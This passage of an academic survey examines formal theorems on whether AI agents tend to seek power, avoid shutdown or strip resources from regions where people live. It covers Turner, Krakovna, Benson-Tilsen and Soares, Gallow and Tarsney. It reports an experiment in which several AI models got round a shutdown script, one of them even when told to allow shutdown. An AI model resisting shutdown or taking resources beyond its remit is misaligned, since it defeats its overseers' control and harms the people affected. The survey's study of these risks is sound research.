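Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, extend the theorem beyond optimal agents. They treat an agent as a procedure that takes a *parameter*, such as a reward function, and produces outcomes with certain probabilities. The procedure is *retargetable* from one set of outcomes, A, to another, B, if a single permutation turns every parameter that makes A more likely than B into one that makes B more likely than A.

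If *n* different permutations can do this, and no two of them ever lead to the same new parameter, the procedure is *n*-retargetable. The permuted parameters also have to be ones that the procedure allows. Turner and Tadepalli prove that in every orbit

(parameters that make B likelier) ≥ *n* × (parameters that make A likelier)

Their example is a position in Pac-Man with three possible outcomes: the ghost kills him, he eats a cherry or he eats an apple. Suppose the outcomes have utilities of 10, 5 and 0 in some order, and the agent picks the outcome with the highest utility. Death has the highest utility in two of the six possible orders. In each of these, swapping death's utility with either the cherry's or the apple's makes the agent pick survival instead. This decision procedure is therefore 2-retargetable from death to survival, and four of the six orders lead to survival.

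The agent doesn't have to maximise anything. One that picks an outcome at random also survives more often than not, because two of the three outcomes involve survival. But an agent that chooses death under every parameter, a procedure Turner and Tadepalli call "stubborn", is not retargetable.

The factor *n* makes the theorem stronger than "at least half". An appendix to *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* proves that, in the world with the fork, avoiding shutdown is optimal for at least three-quarters of every orbit. In Thorstad's example the figure is 81%, counting ties. The appendix also suggests that perhaps only one in a million reward functions makes it optimal for Pac-Man to die immediately. A fourfold tilt in training would be far too small to reverse that ratio.

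However, training can reliably produce outcomes that are vastly outnumbered by the alternatives. Almost every possible string of letters is gibberish, yet a trained language model mostly writes sentences. A ratio of a million to one is alarming only if training leaves most of the million possibilities about as likely as the one we want.

Retargetability doesn't solve the Dreamland problem either. If there are 300 dream end states and three others, an agent that goes to the end state with the highest reward is 100-retargetable towards Dreamland. Turner and Tadepalli no longer assume optimality, but their result still depends on how many outcomes are on each side.

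Turner and Tadepalli's paper does more to answer the objection about inert permutations, because an engineer can change a parameter. They argue that useful training methods tend to be retargetable, since people want to use the same method for many tasks. They illustrate this with *Montezuma's Revenge*, an adventure game in which the player collects items in a temple. DQN, an older reinforcement learning algorithm, can't learn to leave the first room whatever rewards the items carry, so changing those rewards can't retarget it to the other rooms.

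A better algorithm might train an agent to explore three more rooms. The agent can then finish with a key from the first room, a sword from further away, or both. It stays in the first room only if the key is worth more than the sword, so swapping their rewards makes it leave to get the sword. Turner and Tadepalli infer that better algorithms tend to be more retargetable. They speculate that sufficiently advanced ones will train agents that seek power under most settings of the reward function.

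This makes permutations more relevant to engineering, but it doesn't predict which settings engineers will choose. Turner and Tadepalli say that their results aren't concerning if the AI is aligned with human interests, and don't apply if its decisions aren't retargetable. An agent could also be retargetable in some respects but not others. If it accepted shutdown under every setting but otherwise did whatever task it was given, the theorem would not predict that it resists its operators. Such an agent may be difficult to train, but we can't work out how difficult by counting outcomes.

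When Turner and Tadepalli use a reward function as the parameter, they loosely mean one that describes the trained agent's goals. They caution that the reward used in training changes the network and affects how it generalises, but the agent won't necessarily aim at that reward in new situations. They only speculate that different rewards would produce different internal goals. In a later note, Turner dismissed the original theorem's relevance to alignment because of a similar complaint about the role the theorem gives to reward.

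### Goals that training leaves open

Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, try to identify which permutations a trained agent might really have. They divide the states into those the agent visited during training and those it didn't. Their *training-compatible goal set* contains every reward function for which the agent's trained behaviour is optimal in all the visited states. The agent might have learned any of these goals, since they are all consistent with its behaviour in training.

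Their example is CoinRun, a game in which an agent has to reach a coin. During training the coin is always at the end of the level, so "reach the coin" and "reach the end of the level" both fit everything the agent did. When researchers put the coin somewhere else, the agent ignored it and went to the end of the level.

Krakovna and Kramar then place a trained agent in a new state, where it can shut down or do something else. They assume that it can't return from there to any state it visited in training. In their model, the agent collects the reward for shutdown only once, but it can repeatedly collect the reward of a *recurrent* state, which is a state that some policy is certain to bring it back to.

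Suppose shutdown is optimal under some goal compatible with training. If the rewards of shutdown and a recurrent state are swapped, the agent can collect the larger reward repeatedly, so it no longer shuts down. Krakovna and Kramar argue that the new goal fits the training data as well as the old one because both states lie outside training. This argument is strongest if the agent could not have reached either state from the training environment. Otherwise, the swap might have changed which actions were best during training.

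If the exchange works for *n* recurrent states, the agent avoids shutdown under at least *n*/(*n* + 1) of the goals that settle the choice between the two, so nine such states give at least 90%. The number of such states depends on how far-sighted the agent is. A state where it can remain forever qualifies if its discounted visits there total more than one. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, states up to 22 steps away qualify, and with γ = 0.99, states up to 459 steps away do.

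This is the most direct reply to the charge of inertness. The permutations now leave the agent's behaviour in training unchanged, so designers couldn't tell the goals apart from that behaviour alone. But Krakovna and Kramar have to assume that the agent learns a goal at all, and that training picks one at random from the compatible set. They list both as simplifying assumptions, along with finite states and actions, non-negative rewards, a high discount rate and no route back to familiar states. *The Veto Variable* (2026) concludes that their result "moves the idealization from optimality to training-compatibility rather than discharging it".

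Dreamland also changes what their result means. Its states are recurrent, so an agent that goes there to count sheep has avoided shutdown in their sense, just like an agent that fights its operators.

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, argues against the assumption of a random choice. He asks what you would do if you came across somebody's unattended pet albino snake. You could steal it, kill it or use it to scare children. You have probably never been in this situation, but you would walk away, because what you have learned about theft and snakes applies to new cases. If every goal that fitted your past were equally likely, the chance that you would walk away would be at most a half, and it would fall with each further option. Thorstad argues that leading AI systems also learn general features of situations, so a model that wouldn't steal a garden snake is unlikely to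 steal an albino one.

The snake example shows that a random draw is a poor model of learning, but it doesn't show that agents will generalise as their designers want. The CoinRun agent also generalised, but it learned the wrong rule. Thorstad accepts that training may include too little experience of shutdown requests, and says that adding more could improve safety.

He also discusses an experiment by Schlatter and colleagues (2026), who gave thirteen AI models a list of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown script. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 got round the shutdown and continued in 88% to 95% of runs. When the prompt told them to allow shutdown, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind found that resistance disappeared in the three models they tested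 once the instructions also explained how to comply.

We couldn't have predicted from a count of states that a few words would make so much difference. We also don't need a count to explain why the models resisted at first. They had a list of problems to finish, and shutdown would have interrupted them. Dreamland would have interrupted them too, however many states it had.

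## A universe divided into regions: taking resources from what the agent does not value

Dreamland is a problem for Turner and colleagues' theorem because that theorem counts end states. An older model, by Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), doesn't count end states. In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, they take a single goal and work out when an agent with that goal will extract resources from parts of the universe it doesn't care about. They were partly answering writers who expected a powerful AI to leave humanity alone because resources are so abundant. Resources are the only link between parts of the universe in this model, whereas Turner and colleagues later dropped resources and worked with states alone.

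### Regions and resources

The model universe consists of *n* regions. At each time step the agent chooses an action for every region, and a region's next state depends only on its current state and that action. The agent also has a pool of resources to divide among the regions, and the actions it can take in a region depend on the resources it allocates there. Actions may use up resources or produce new ones, which go back into the pool. A resource can be energy, matter, or a technology. Benson-Tilsen and Soares represent space travel by giving the agent no influence over a distant region until it has obtained and spent the resources needed to get there.

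After a finite number of steps the agent halts. Its utility depends only on the final state *s* of the universe, and it is a sum over the regions:

U(s) = U₁(s₁) + U₂(s₂) + … + Uₙ(sₙ)

The agent is *indifferent* to region *i* if Uᵢ is the same for every state of that region. It then acts there only to get resources for use elsewhere.

### When an optimal agent has to take something

A *null* action produces no new resources. A *cheap lunch* is a plan for one region in which every step returns at least what the agent put in, and at least one step produces something new. Benson-Tilsen and Soares have in mind things like solar panels, which eventually repay the energy used to build them. Strictly, panels fit the definition only if the modeller treats construction and repayment as a single time step.

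Theorem 1 gives the agent permission. If an optimal strategy leaves enough resources idle for a cheap lunch in a region to which the agent is indifferent, then at least one optimal strategy takes new resources from that region. Theorem 2 gives conditions under which all of them do. Let *u* be the highest utility the agent can get from the other regions without any new resources from region *i*. Let *b* be a plan for the other regions and *c* a cheap lunch in region *i*, such that

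- *c* uses only resources that *b* leaves idle at the time,
- *c* produces the extra resources that *b* needs, and
- U(b) > u.

If the agent is indifferent to region *i*, every optimal strategy then includes a non-null action there. Combining *b* with *c* earns U(b) + Uᵢ, while a strategy with only null actions in region *i* earns at most u + Uᵢ. Since Uᵢ is constant, the combination earns more.

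Theorem 3 covers an agent that cares about the region to a limited extent. If Δᵢ is the difference in utility between the best and worst states of region *i*, the same conclusion holds whenever

U(b) > u + Δᵢ

Even if the cheap lunch left the region in its worst state, the gain elsewhere would make up for it.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares conclude that most agents will have a strong incentive to acquire resources. "Most" is informal here, because the theorems involve no distribution over goals. Objections to counting states or permutations therefore don't affect the theorems, but we also can't use them to determine how many agents meet their conditions.

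### A meadow and a workshop

Suppose an agent wants paperclips in a workshop and is indifferent to a meadow. It has 2 units of material, and the workshop turns each unit into a paperclip worth 1. Dismantling the meadow takes 2 units and returns 10, including the original 2. The agent can finish with 2 paperclips if it leaves the meadow alone and 10 if it dismantles it. Here *u* is 2 and U(b) is 10, so the agent dismantles the meadow. Small changes to the example can reverse this:

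| Situation | Utility if the meadow stays | Utility if the agent dismantles it | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original case | 2 | 10 | Dismantle |
| The agent values the intact meadow at 3 | 5 | 10 | Dismantle |
| The agent values the intact meadow at 12 | 14 | 10 | Leave |
| Dismantling costs 12 units, and the agent starts with 12 | 12 | 10 | Leave |
| The workshop has room for only 2 paperclips | 2 | 2 | Either |

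The agent has to value the intact meadow at more than 8 to leave it alone, but that threshold depends on the workshop as well as the meadow. If each paperclip were worth 5, the threshold would be 40. In the last row, where extra material is useless, the two choices tie, and Benson-Tilsen and Soares don't specify which optimal strategy the agent picks. Any positive value on the intact meadow would break the tie and save it.

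A non-null action also needn't be destructive. Suppose the agent values the intact meadow at 5 and could mow it without harm for a net gain of 4 units. Mowing is then worth 2 + 4 + 5 = 11, dismantling is worth 10 and doing nothing is worth 7. The condition of Theorem 3 holds, since 10 is greater than 2 + 5, but the agent takes only hay and leaves the meadow intact. An agent indifferent to the meadow would get 6 from mowing and 10 from dismantling, so it would dismantle the meadow.

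Richer sources elsewhere don't protect the meadow. If mining an asteroid took 2 units of resources and returned 20, the agent would go there first and come back with more than enough to dismantle the meadow too. Benson-Tilsen and Soares make the same reply to the claim that an AI would ignore Earth. Anyone who claims this has to show that stripping Earth *as well* would use more resources than it yields.

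They find this implausible, because a square metre of land receives around 10⁷ joules of sunlight a day, while the biomass on it holds 10⁸ joules on average. About ten days of sunlight therefore carry as much energy as everything living on the land, so an agent that wanted energy might clear a forest mainly to make room for solar panels.

### The Bit Universe

Benson-Tilsen and Soares illustrate the theorems with a toy world, the Bit Universe. Each region has *m* cells, and each cell contains 0, 1 or X, where X stands for disorder. The agent can burn a 0 or a 1, which permanently turns it into X and yields one unit of energy. It can also spend a unit of energy to change a 0 into a 1 or a 1 into a 0. Its utility is the number of 1s in each region, multiplied by the weight it gives that region.

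Suppose the agent gives region *h* a weight of zero and values all the others, and that at least *m* cells outside *h* start as 0. Then every optimal strategy burns all or all but one of the cells in *h*. If *h* has a positive weight, the agent burns its cells or sets them to 1, leaving at most one 0 at the end.

A case with two regions of four cells each is small enough to work out by hand. Region *h* starts as 0110. The other region starts as 0000 and has a weight of 1.

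| Weight *w* on *h* | *h* at the end | Other region at the end | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1/2 | XXXX | 1111 | 4 |
| Between 1/2 and 1 | X11X | 111X | 3 + 2w |
| Above 1 | 1111 | 1XXX | 1 + 4w |

The agent never leaves *h* as 0110. At low weights it uses the whole region as fuel, at middling weights it burns only the cells it doesn't value, and at high weights it rebuilds the region with resources taken from the other one. Benson-Tilsen and Soares imagine that people live in *h* and have preferences about its state. The agent is unlikely to satisfy those preferences at any weight, because it pushes the region to an extreme that the people didn't choose. At a high weight, the agent would leave *h* unchanged if it already consisted entirely of 1s.

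### Simplification as a by-product

Suppose *h* could have started as any of the 16 patterns of 0s and 1s. An agent that does not value *h* turns all of them into XXXX, so the region's variety falls from 4 bits to 0. This gives the agent four units of energy, which would let it create any of 16 patterns in the other region, increasing its choice there from 0 bits to 4. Without that energy, and without burning part of the other region, it could only leave 0000 as it was.

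Strictly, burning *h* doesn't enlarge the full set of futures the agent could bring about, because it could already burn *h*. The agent gives up every future in which *h* is intact and gains more choice in the region it cares about. The preservation reading assumes that an agent has a reason to avoid such irreversible losses, but this agent already knows that keeping *h* intact adds no value for it.

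The agent simplifies *h* as a by-product of using it as fuel, not to make the world easier to control. A 0 yields as much energy as a 1, so the agent would burn a perfectly regular 0000 as readily as 0110. Ashby's regulator, by contrast, would gain nothing by removing a source of disturbance that never varied.

The region's variety falls to zero only because the model represents every disordered cell as X, whereas a real heap of ash has an enormous number of microscopic arrangements. The theorems also don't imply that the whole world must become less varied. An agent that cleared a field of wheat to make a thousand different sculptures might make the world more varied.

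People in *h* are part of the region's state, so they may lose their homes or food for the same reason that the meadow disappears, even if they pose no threat to the agent. Benson-Tilsen and Soares expect the agent to trade with them only while trade yields more than taking resources by force or other means, though their model has no detailed account of people who can resist.

### Which objections affect this conclusion?

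Tarsney objects that the model assumes a specific kind of environment, with discrete regions and particular rules for how they change and generate resources. He argues that results that depend on these assumptions give only limited support to a claim about a wide range of goals and situations. The assumptions do affect how often an indifferent agent would strip a region, and Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that independent regions are not entirely realistic. If the meadow absorbed floodwater that would otherwise destroy 9 paperclips, dismantling it would leave the agent with 1 paperclip instead of 2, so the agent would leave it alone. An agent indifferent to nature might therefore preserve a good deal of it for practical reasons, until it found a substitute. If it could build a flood wall using 3 units, it would do so and dismantle the meadow.

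Tarsney proves that an agent with any non-trivial goal will almost surely choose a position that expands what it can bring about in every direction. This may support resource-seeking without assuming regions, since extra money, energy or computing power might expand the agent's options in this way, although he warns that the connection is highly idealised. He also notes that most choices close off some possibilities. Dismantling the meadow closes off every future that contains it, so his result doesn't apply to that choice. Benson-Tilsen and Soares can handle it because they specify how much the agent values those futures.

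In his 2024 working paper, Thorstad accepts the claim about indifferent agents, calling it "plausible, but not especially novel". As an example, he writes that he cares little for the welfare of coffee beans and grinds them to powder every morning. Benson-Tilsen and Soares also say that their theorems will seem trivial to readers who find Omohundro's argument obvious.

Thorstad mainly objects that an argument for existential catastrophe also has to cover agents that care about people. Theorem 3 shows that such agents may take resources from one region to do more good in another, as most decision-makers sometimes do and should. It doesn't show that they would take enough to disempower humanity permanently. This is a serious gap in the argument for catastrophe, but a region can lose much of its variety even if no one is disempowered.

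Thorstad also points out that designers could give the human region a large weight. In the Bit Universe this would prevent the agent from stripping *h*, but with a weight above 1 the agent would still turn 0110 into 1111. To preserve the region, designers would have to make the agent value it as it is, or as its inhabitants want it to be. Benson-Tilsen and Soares recommend looking for goals that give an agent the right incentives towards regions where people live.

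Benson-Tilsen and Soares disagree with Thorstad about how hard this is. They stress that human preferences are complicated and independent of the agent's. Thorstad replies that their theorems don't support this claim, and that existing AI systems can already reproduce a wide range of human moral judgments. He thinks it odd to model an agent as wise enough to disempower humanity but too foolish to respond to the reasons against doing so. However, an agent can understand those reasons without being moved by them, and the theorems depend only on what it values.

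We can also use the meadow to test two remedies Thorstad suggests. One is to put an upper bound on the agent's utility. If the workshop's output can never be worth more than 6, dismantling the meadow gains the agent at most 4, so an agent that values the meadow at 5 leaves it alone, but an agent indifferent to the meadow still dismantles it.

The other remedy is to multiply the utility of each act by the probability that people would judge it not morally catastrophic. If that probability is 0.1 for dismantling the meadow, the 10 paperclips count as only 1, and even an indifferent agent does better by leaving the meadow alone. But few people would call the loss of one meadow a catastrophe. If the probability is 0.99, the paperclips count as 9.9, and the agent dismantles this meadow and then, by the same calculation, the next one.

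## Agents with random desires: leaving less to chance against having more choices

Benson-Tilsen and Soares start from a given goal and work out what the agent would take from the world. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), assumes that we know nothing about the goal. He imagines a superintelligent agent that always picks the best means to its ends, draws those ends at random, and asks which choices are more likely than others. He finds a bias towards acts that leave less to chance and another towards acts that allow more choices later. These biases appear to have opposite effects on variety, since the first seems to favour a more predictable world and the second a wider range of options.

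Gallow disputes Bostrom's claim that most agents would pursue things like survival, technology and resources. He argues that something can be useful to have without being rational to pursue. A billion dollars would help Gallow achieve his aims, but he is unlikely to try to become a billionaire because of the time it would take and the risk of failure. Similarly, an agent that only wants to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible would be irrational to stop and gather resources.

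### Drawing desires at random

In Gallow's framework, a *world* is a complete history of the universe. The agent's desires are represented by a number for each world, which is higher the more the agent likes that world. An act's *expected utility* is the average of these numbers, weighted by how likely the act is to lead to each world. The agent chooses the act with the highest expected utility.

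Gallow puts three conditions on the random draw. Every world has the same expected number. A world's number is as likely to be a given amount above that expected value as the same amount below it. How much the agent likes some worlds is independent of how much it likes the others. Gallow grants for the sake of argument that an AI's desires would resemble such a draw if nobody had designed them, though he thinks it fair to doubt this, and to doubt that an AI needs desires at all.

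Worlds are complete histories, so they include the agent's own choices. Gallow calls decisions described in this much detail *grand-world* decisions. No world can result from two different acts, so the agent can care about how it reaches an outcome as well as the outcome itself. An agent that loves calculating digits of π might dislike interrupting its calculations to disempower humanity, even if it could calculate faster afterwards.

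Under these assumptions, for any two acts A and B, a random agent is as likely to prefer A to B as the reverse (Gallow's Proposition 3). So a bias can appear only when the agent has at least three acts to choose from, or when one act leads to further choices.

### Leaving less to chance

Suppose an agent can choose either of two outcomes for certain, or an even gamble between two others. The values of the four outcomes are drawn independently from the uniform distribution between 0 and 1. The gamble is worth the average of its two outcomes, and averages are less often extreme than single draws. An act usually needs a high value to be the best of three, so the gamble is less likely to be best than either certain outcome.

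If the gamble is worth *g*, the chance that both sure outcomes are worth less is *g*². The gamble is therefore best with probability

E[g²] = (1/2)² + 1/24 = 7/24

or 29.2%. Each sure outcome is best for 35.4% of desires. The gamble is also worst for only 29.2% of desires, and it comes second for the remaining 41.7%.

Gallow measures how little an act leaves to chance by squaring the probability it gives to each world, adding the squares and taking the square root:

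‖P‖ = √(Σ P(W)²)

A certain outcome scores 1 and wider gambles score less. The last column shows how often a gamble beats two sure outcomes, again with uniform desires:

| Equally likely outcomes in the gamble | ‖P‖ | Share of desires for which the gamble is best |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (a third sure outcome) | 1.00 | 33.3% |
| 2 | 0.71 | 29.2% |
| 4 | 0.50 | 27.1% |
| 10 | 0.32 | 25.8% |

Proposition 4 covers desires drawn from a normal distribution, the bell curve. In any grand-world decision with at least three acts, raising an act's ‖P‖ while the other acts stay the same makes that act more likely to be best. In the example, the even gamble would be best 30.4% of the time with normally distributed desires.

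Gallow also proves that each of *n* acts has at least a 1/2^(n−1) chance of being chosen. For three acts, this minimum is 25%, the figure the table approaches, so the bias is modest, but it grows with the number of alternatives. When the alternatives are nine sure outcomes, the even gamble is best for only 3.6% of desires, while each sure outcome is best for 10.7%.

10.7% is still a small chance. Gallow compares the bias to people's fondness for round numbers. Someone asked for a number between one and a billion is more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but is very unlikely to say either.

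He also sees no reason to think that the things on Bostrom's list generally leave less to chance. An agent that makes itself cleverer can't foresee what it will then choose. If the agent is a new and disruptive presence in the world, even staying alive may leave more to chance than dying.

### Having more choices later

Suppose one act fixes a single outcome, while another lets the agent choose later between two different ones. Each of the three outcomes is equally likely to be the one the agent values most, so the agent prefers the second act for 2/3 of desires. If the second act leaves *k* outcomes to choose from, the share is k/(k + 1).

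In Gallow's example, *Take or Wait?*, the agent can either take today's prize, which ends the game, or wait for tomorrow's. If there are five prizes in all, the best one comes after the first day in 80% of cases, so the agent usually waits.

Gallow distinguishes two ways of making such a series of choices. A *resolute* agent compares complete plans at the start and sticks to the best one. Four of the five plans here begin by waiting, so it waits 80% of the time. A *sophisticated* agent chooses again at each step, taking into account what it expects its later self to do. On the first day, it compares the first prize with the best of the other four, so it also waits 80% of the time.

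The two approaches can also lead to different choices. In another of Gallow's examples, an agent wants only paperclips. Yesterday, a flawless predictor gave the agent 100 paperclips if it predicted that the agent would later hand one over. The agent can first give up 90 paperclips to avoid learning what the prediction was. The agent judges each act by how glad it would be to learn that it had chosen that act.

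Once the agent knows the prediction, handing over a paperclip gains it nothing. A sophisticated agent expects that it would then refuse, in which case the predictor would have given it nothing. It therefore gives up 90 paperclips to stay ignorant, hands over one more and ends up with 9. A resolute agent keeps the 90, learns the prediction, hands over the one paperclip as planned and ends up with 99.

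So an agent that rechooses at each step may give something up to prevent its later self from getting information. Gallow also gives more ordinary reasons for avoiding a large number of options. Choosing takes effort, and having more options than others may cause resentment.

The same mechanism produces a third bias, towards keeping one's desires. Suppose the agent can choose between *a* and *b* if it keeps its desires, but will certainly choose *a* if it changes them. Keeping them leaves two options and changing them leaves one, so with uniform desires the agent keeps them 2/3 of the time. Gallow considers this the most plausible item on Bostrom's list.

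A bias towards more choices is not a bias towards survival, because an act can offer the possibility of many choices without guaranteeing them. Gallow illustrates this with Russian roulette. The agent can stop playing, which is safe and ends the game, or pull a trigger that kills it one time in six. If it survives, it gets the same choice again. With uniform desires, an agent that works backwards from the last round pulls the trigger at least once as follows:

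| Rounds available | Share of desires for which the agent plays |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 63% |
| 3 | 68% |

This looks bizarre because the random draw gives the agent no special dislike of worlds in which it dies. "Survived two rounds and then stopped" also counts as a different world from "never played", so each extra round adds another world that the agent might like best.

### When the two biases conflict

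An agent can enter either a yard or a market. In the yard, it will choose between two outcomes and get its choice for certain. In the market, it will choose among several deals. Each deal ends in one of two ways with equal probability, depending on how a trader responds. If all the outcomes are different and their values are independent and uniform, the agent enters the market this often:

| Deals in the market | Share that choose the market | Share if every deal had one certain outcome |
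|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.2% | 33.3% |
| 2 | 40.8% | 50.0% |
| 3 | 47.7% | 60.0% |
| 4 | 52.5% | 66.7% |

With three deals, the market offers more choices than the yard, but the agent is still slightly more likely to choose the more predictable yard. With four deals, the agent is more likely to choose the market. Which bias is stronger therefore depends on how many options there are and how uncertain each one is.

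Gallow discussed this conflict with a reader of an earlier draft, *Instrumental Convergence?*. The reader described a long decision in which an agent could improve its technology or gather resources early on, and expected most agents with random desires to do so. Gallow replied that plans that begin with power-seeking are favoured because there are more of them, but disfavoured because they are less predictable. He had "no idea" which bias would be stronger in the reader's example. The reader then pointed out that any two complete plans can be equally likely to beat each other even if almost all the best plans begin by improving technology. Gallow's general results therefore show that we need to know the decision to tell how often an agent would seek power first, not that it would rarely do so.

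Other readers objected to the assumption that the values of different worlds are independent. Most agents would presumably value two histories about equally if they differed only in the colour of one car, which would shrink both biases. A gamble between two outcomes that the agent values identically is as good as a sure outcome, so it beats both of two sure alternatives 33.3% of the time instead of 29.2%. A later choice between two such outcomes beats a fixed one half the time instead of 2/3 of the time.

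Thorstad concludes more broadly that arguments for power-seeking need more substantive assumptions about what AI systems are like and what motivates them. That is a fair reading of Gallow's results, but it also applies to arguments that such systems are safe, because random desires don't make an agent more likely to choose a quiet life than conquest.

### A predictable act and a predictable world

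The last column of the market table compares two different markets, so it doesn't show that the agent would want to make the traders predictable. An agent in the first market would have to act to turn it into the second, and that act has uncertain consequences of its own.

For example, suppose that leaving a town alone leads to one of two equally likely histories, while trying to remove its inhabitants leads to one of four, also equally likely, depending on how they respond. Leaving the town alone has a ‖P‖ of 0.71, and trying to empty it has a ‖P‖ of 0.50. The bias towards leaving less to chance therefore favours leaving the people alone, even though nothing unpredictable happens after the attempt to remove them.

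Gallow makes this argument about human extinction. He doubts that a future without humanity would necessarily be more predictable. Even if it were, he adds, a plan to bring it about might depend heavily on how people reacted. He also suggests that removing people might leave the agent with fewer choices.

The argument is weaker for an agent powerful enough to be sure of success. A guaranteed way of emptying the town would have a ‖P‖ of 1, but so would any other act with a guaranteed result, such as building a wall around the town or going somewhere else. If the agent could empty the town, leave it alone or take one other act with a guaranteed result, it would empty the town for 35.4% of uniform desires and leave it alone for 29.2%. If it could only empty the town or leave it alone, each would be best half the time.

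A predictable act can also produce a varied world. ‖P‖ measures how sure the agent is about which history will follow, not how much variety that history contains. If an agent knew exactly how a forest of a thousand species would grow, planting it would have a ‖P‖ of 1.

Gallow's agent also differs from Ashby's regulator, which already has a target outcome and is helped towards it by removing a disturbance. Gallow's bias doesn't depend on a target. Sure acts rank first more often only because a gamble's value averages good outcomes with worse ones.

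### Power as a set of lotteries

Gallow doubts that the bias he finds towards more choices is a bias towards power in any natural sense. Tarsney takes up that question with weaker assumptions about the agent's goals. His agent moves through a *decision tree*. At some points the agent chooses a branch, at others the branch is random with fixed probabilities, and every path ends in a final outcome. Each strategy gives the agent a *lottery*, meaning a probability for every outcome. An agent's power at a point in the tree depends on the whole set of lotteries it can get from there.

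Tarsney's *random agent* maximises expected utility and chooses at random between tied options. The distribution of its utilities must treat all outcomes alike, so that swapping the utilities of two outcomes gives an equally likely goal. The distribution also can't rule out any range of goals, and it must give zero probability to indifference between all outcomes. The utilities don't have to be independent, but because the distribution treats every pair of outcomes alike, it can't link the values of similar outcomes more closely than those of dissimilar ones. The objection about similar worlds therefore still applies.

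He then defines three grades of instrumental convergence for a ranking of positions. When a random agent has to choose between two positions, the ranking is *weakly* convergent if the agent is always at least as likely to choose the higher position as the lower one, *strictly* convergent if it is always more likely to choose the higher position, and *absolutely* convergent if it always does so with probability 1. These claims must hold for every distribution that meets Tarsney's conditions.

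Four definitions of power produce different grades:

| One position gives more power than another if its lotteries | Grade of convergence |
|---|---|
| include all of the other's, and more | Strict |
| extend beyond the other's in every direction | Absolute |
| include a relabelled copy of the other's, and more | Weak |
| extend beyond a relabelled copy in every direction | Strict |

In a small example of the first definition, one branch leads to outcome *a* and the other allows a choice between *a* and *b*. If the agent prefers *b*, which happens half the time, it takes the second branch. If it prefers *a*, the branches tie and it picks one at random. It therefore chooses the branch with more options 75% of the time. In Gallow's framework the share would be 2/3, because getting *a* at once and choosing *a* later would be different worlds that the agent might value differently.

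That difference also explains why Tarsney and Gallow reach different conclusions about survival. Tarsney reasons that, with some idealisation, an agent that stays alive could get the same lottery as a dead one by doing nothing, so survival never reduces its power. Gallow's agent may care whether it is dead or merely idle, so it can have a reason to prefer death.

Relabelling means swapping outcomes, as in the permutations that Turner and colleagues use. It lets Tarsney compare positions that lead to different outcomes, but it weakens the result. In his example, going up gives probabilities of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6 for outcomes 1, 2 and 3. Going down allows a choice between two lotteries:

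| | Outcome 1 | Outcome 2 | Outcome 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| Down, first lottery | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/6 |
| Down, second lottery | 1/6 | 2/3 | 1/6 |

The first lottery below is a copy of the one above with outcomes 1 and 2 swapped, and the second is an extra option. A random agent is still equally likely to go up or down, because it goes up if it prefers outcome 1 to outcome 2 and down if it prefers outcome 2. The extra lottery only benefits agents that would have gone down anyway.

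Any agent that isn't indifferent to everything will also accept some small chance of a bad outcome to reach a more powerful position, if that position extends its lotteries in every direction. Tarsney allows that an agent might be averse to seeking power as such. In that case no goal would be absolutely convergent, but he thinks the weaker grades of convergence could still hold, because an agent with unknown goals is as likely to be attracted to seeking power as averse to it.

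### Why power cannot rank every option

All four definitions leave some positions unranked. Tarsney proves that any ranking that compares every pair of positions will, for at least one pair, wrongly predict what random agents from some permitted distribution tend to choose.

His proof uses a choice between two powers. With the first, the agent can strike out one of *n* outcomes, and chance then picks among the rest with equal probability. With the second, it can triple the weight of one outcome, which gives that outcome a probability of 3/(n + 2) and each of the others 1/(n + 2). With ten outcomes, the best expected utilities are:

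| Utilities of the ten outcomes | Strike one out | Triple one |
|---|---|---|
| One is worth 0 and nine are worth 1 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| One is worth 1 and nine are worth 0 | 0.11 | 0.25 |
| Independent and uniform, on average | 0.55 | 0.57 |

An agent that is easy to please mainly wants to avoid the one bad outcome, so it prefers the first power, while an agent that is hard to please prefers the second. Both sets of utilities treat the ten outcomes alike, since any outcome could be the special one. Tarsney's conditions forbid ruling out other goals, as both sets do, but permitted distributions can come as close to these sets as we like. Ranking the first power higher is therefore wrong for agents that are mostly hard to please, and ranking the second higher is wrong for agents that are mostly easy to please.

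The two agents would also treat variety differently. Once the easily pleased agent has ruled out the bad outcome, it can leave the other nine to chance. The hard-to-please agent wants one particular state of the world, and loses something whenever any other state remains possible. We can't tell which kind of agent we have from the fact that it seeks power.

### Absolute power

Tarsney thinks prediction becomes easier if an agent has a good chance of *absolute power*, which he defines as the ability to bring about any outcome with probability 1. Both agents in the table could then get a utility of 1. No position is better than absolute power for any agent, so the disagreement about which kind of power matters disappears. He extends this to near-absolute power, because small changes in the available lotteries only slightly change their expected utility.

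An agent may still decide that absolute power isn't worth the risk. Suppose a failed attempt would leave the agent with a utility of 0. The hard-to-please agent that can triple one outcome would accept a chance of failure of up to 75%, because it currently expects only 0.25. The easy-to-please agent that can strike out the bad outcome would accept no risk at all, because it already expects 1. Tarsney likewise says that most agents will find absolute power tempting unless their other prospects are already very good or seeking power has very large downsides. He thinks we may learn relatively little from instrumental convergence in a world like ours, where nobody can hope for anything close to absolute power and seeking power is risky.

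Under Tarsney's definition, an agent can have "absolute power" even when others are able to interfere. He describes a group of friends ordering a pizza. They all like mushrooms and green peppers, but each would defer to anyone who suggested other toppings. Each friend can therefore bring about any outcome with certainty, so they all have absolute power at the same time.

The friends can still object, because absolute power requires only that they wouldn't do so in a way that changed the result. A decision tree, like an MDP, represents other people only through its structure and probabilities. The definition doesn't depend on why they would act as they do, so the agent has the same power over the toppings whether a friend gives way out of kindness or is physically prevented from objecting.

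They may have different effects on its power over everything else. If one possible outcome is that all the friends eat together, an agent that had killed one of them could no longer bring it about, so it would no longer have absolute power in the strict sense. An agent that didn't care about that outcome would lose nothing it valued.

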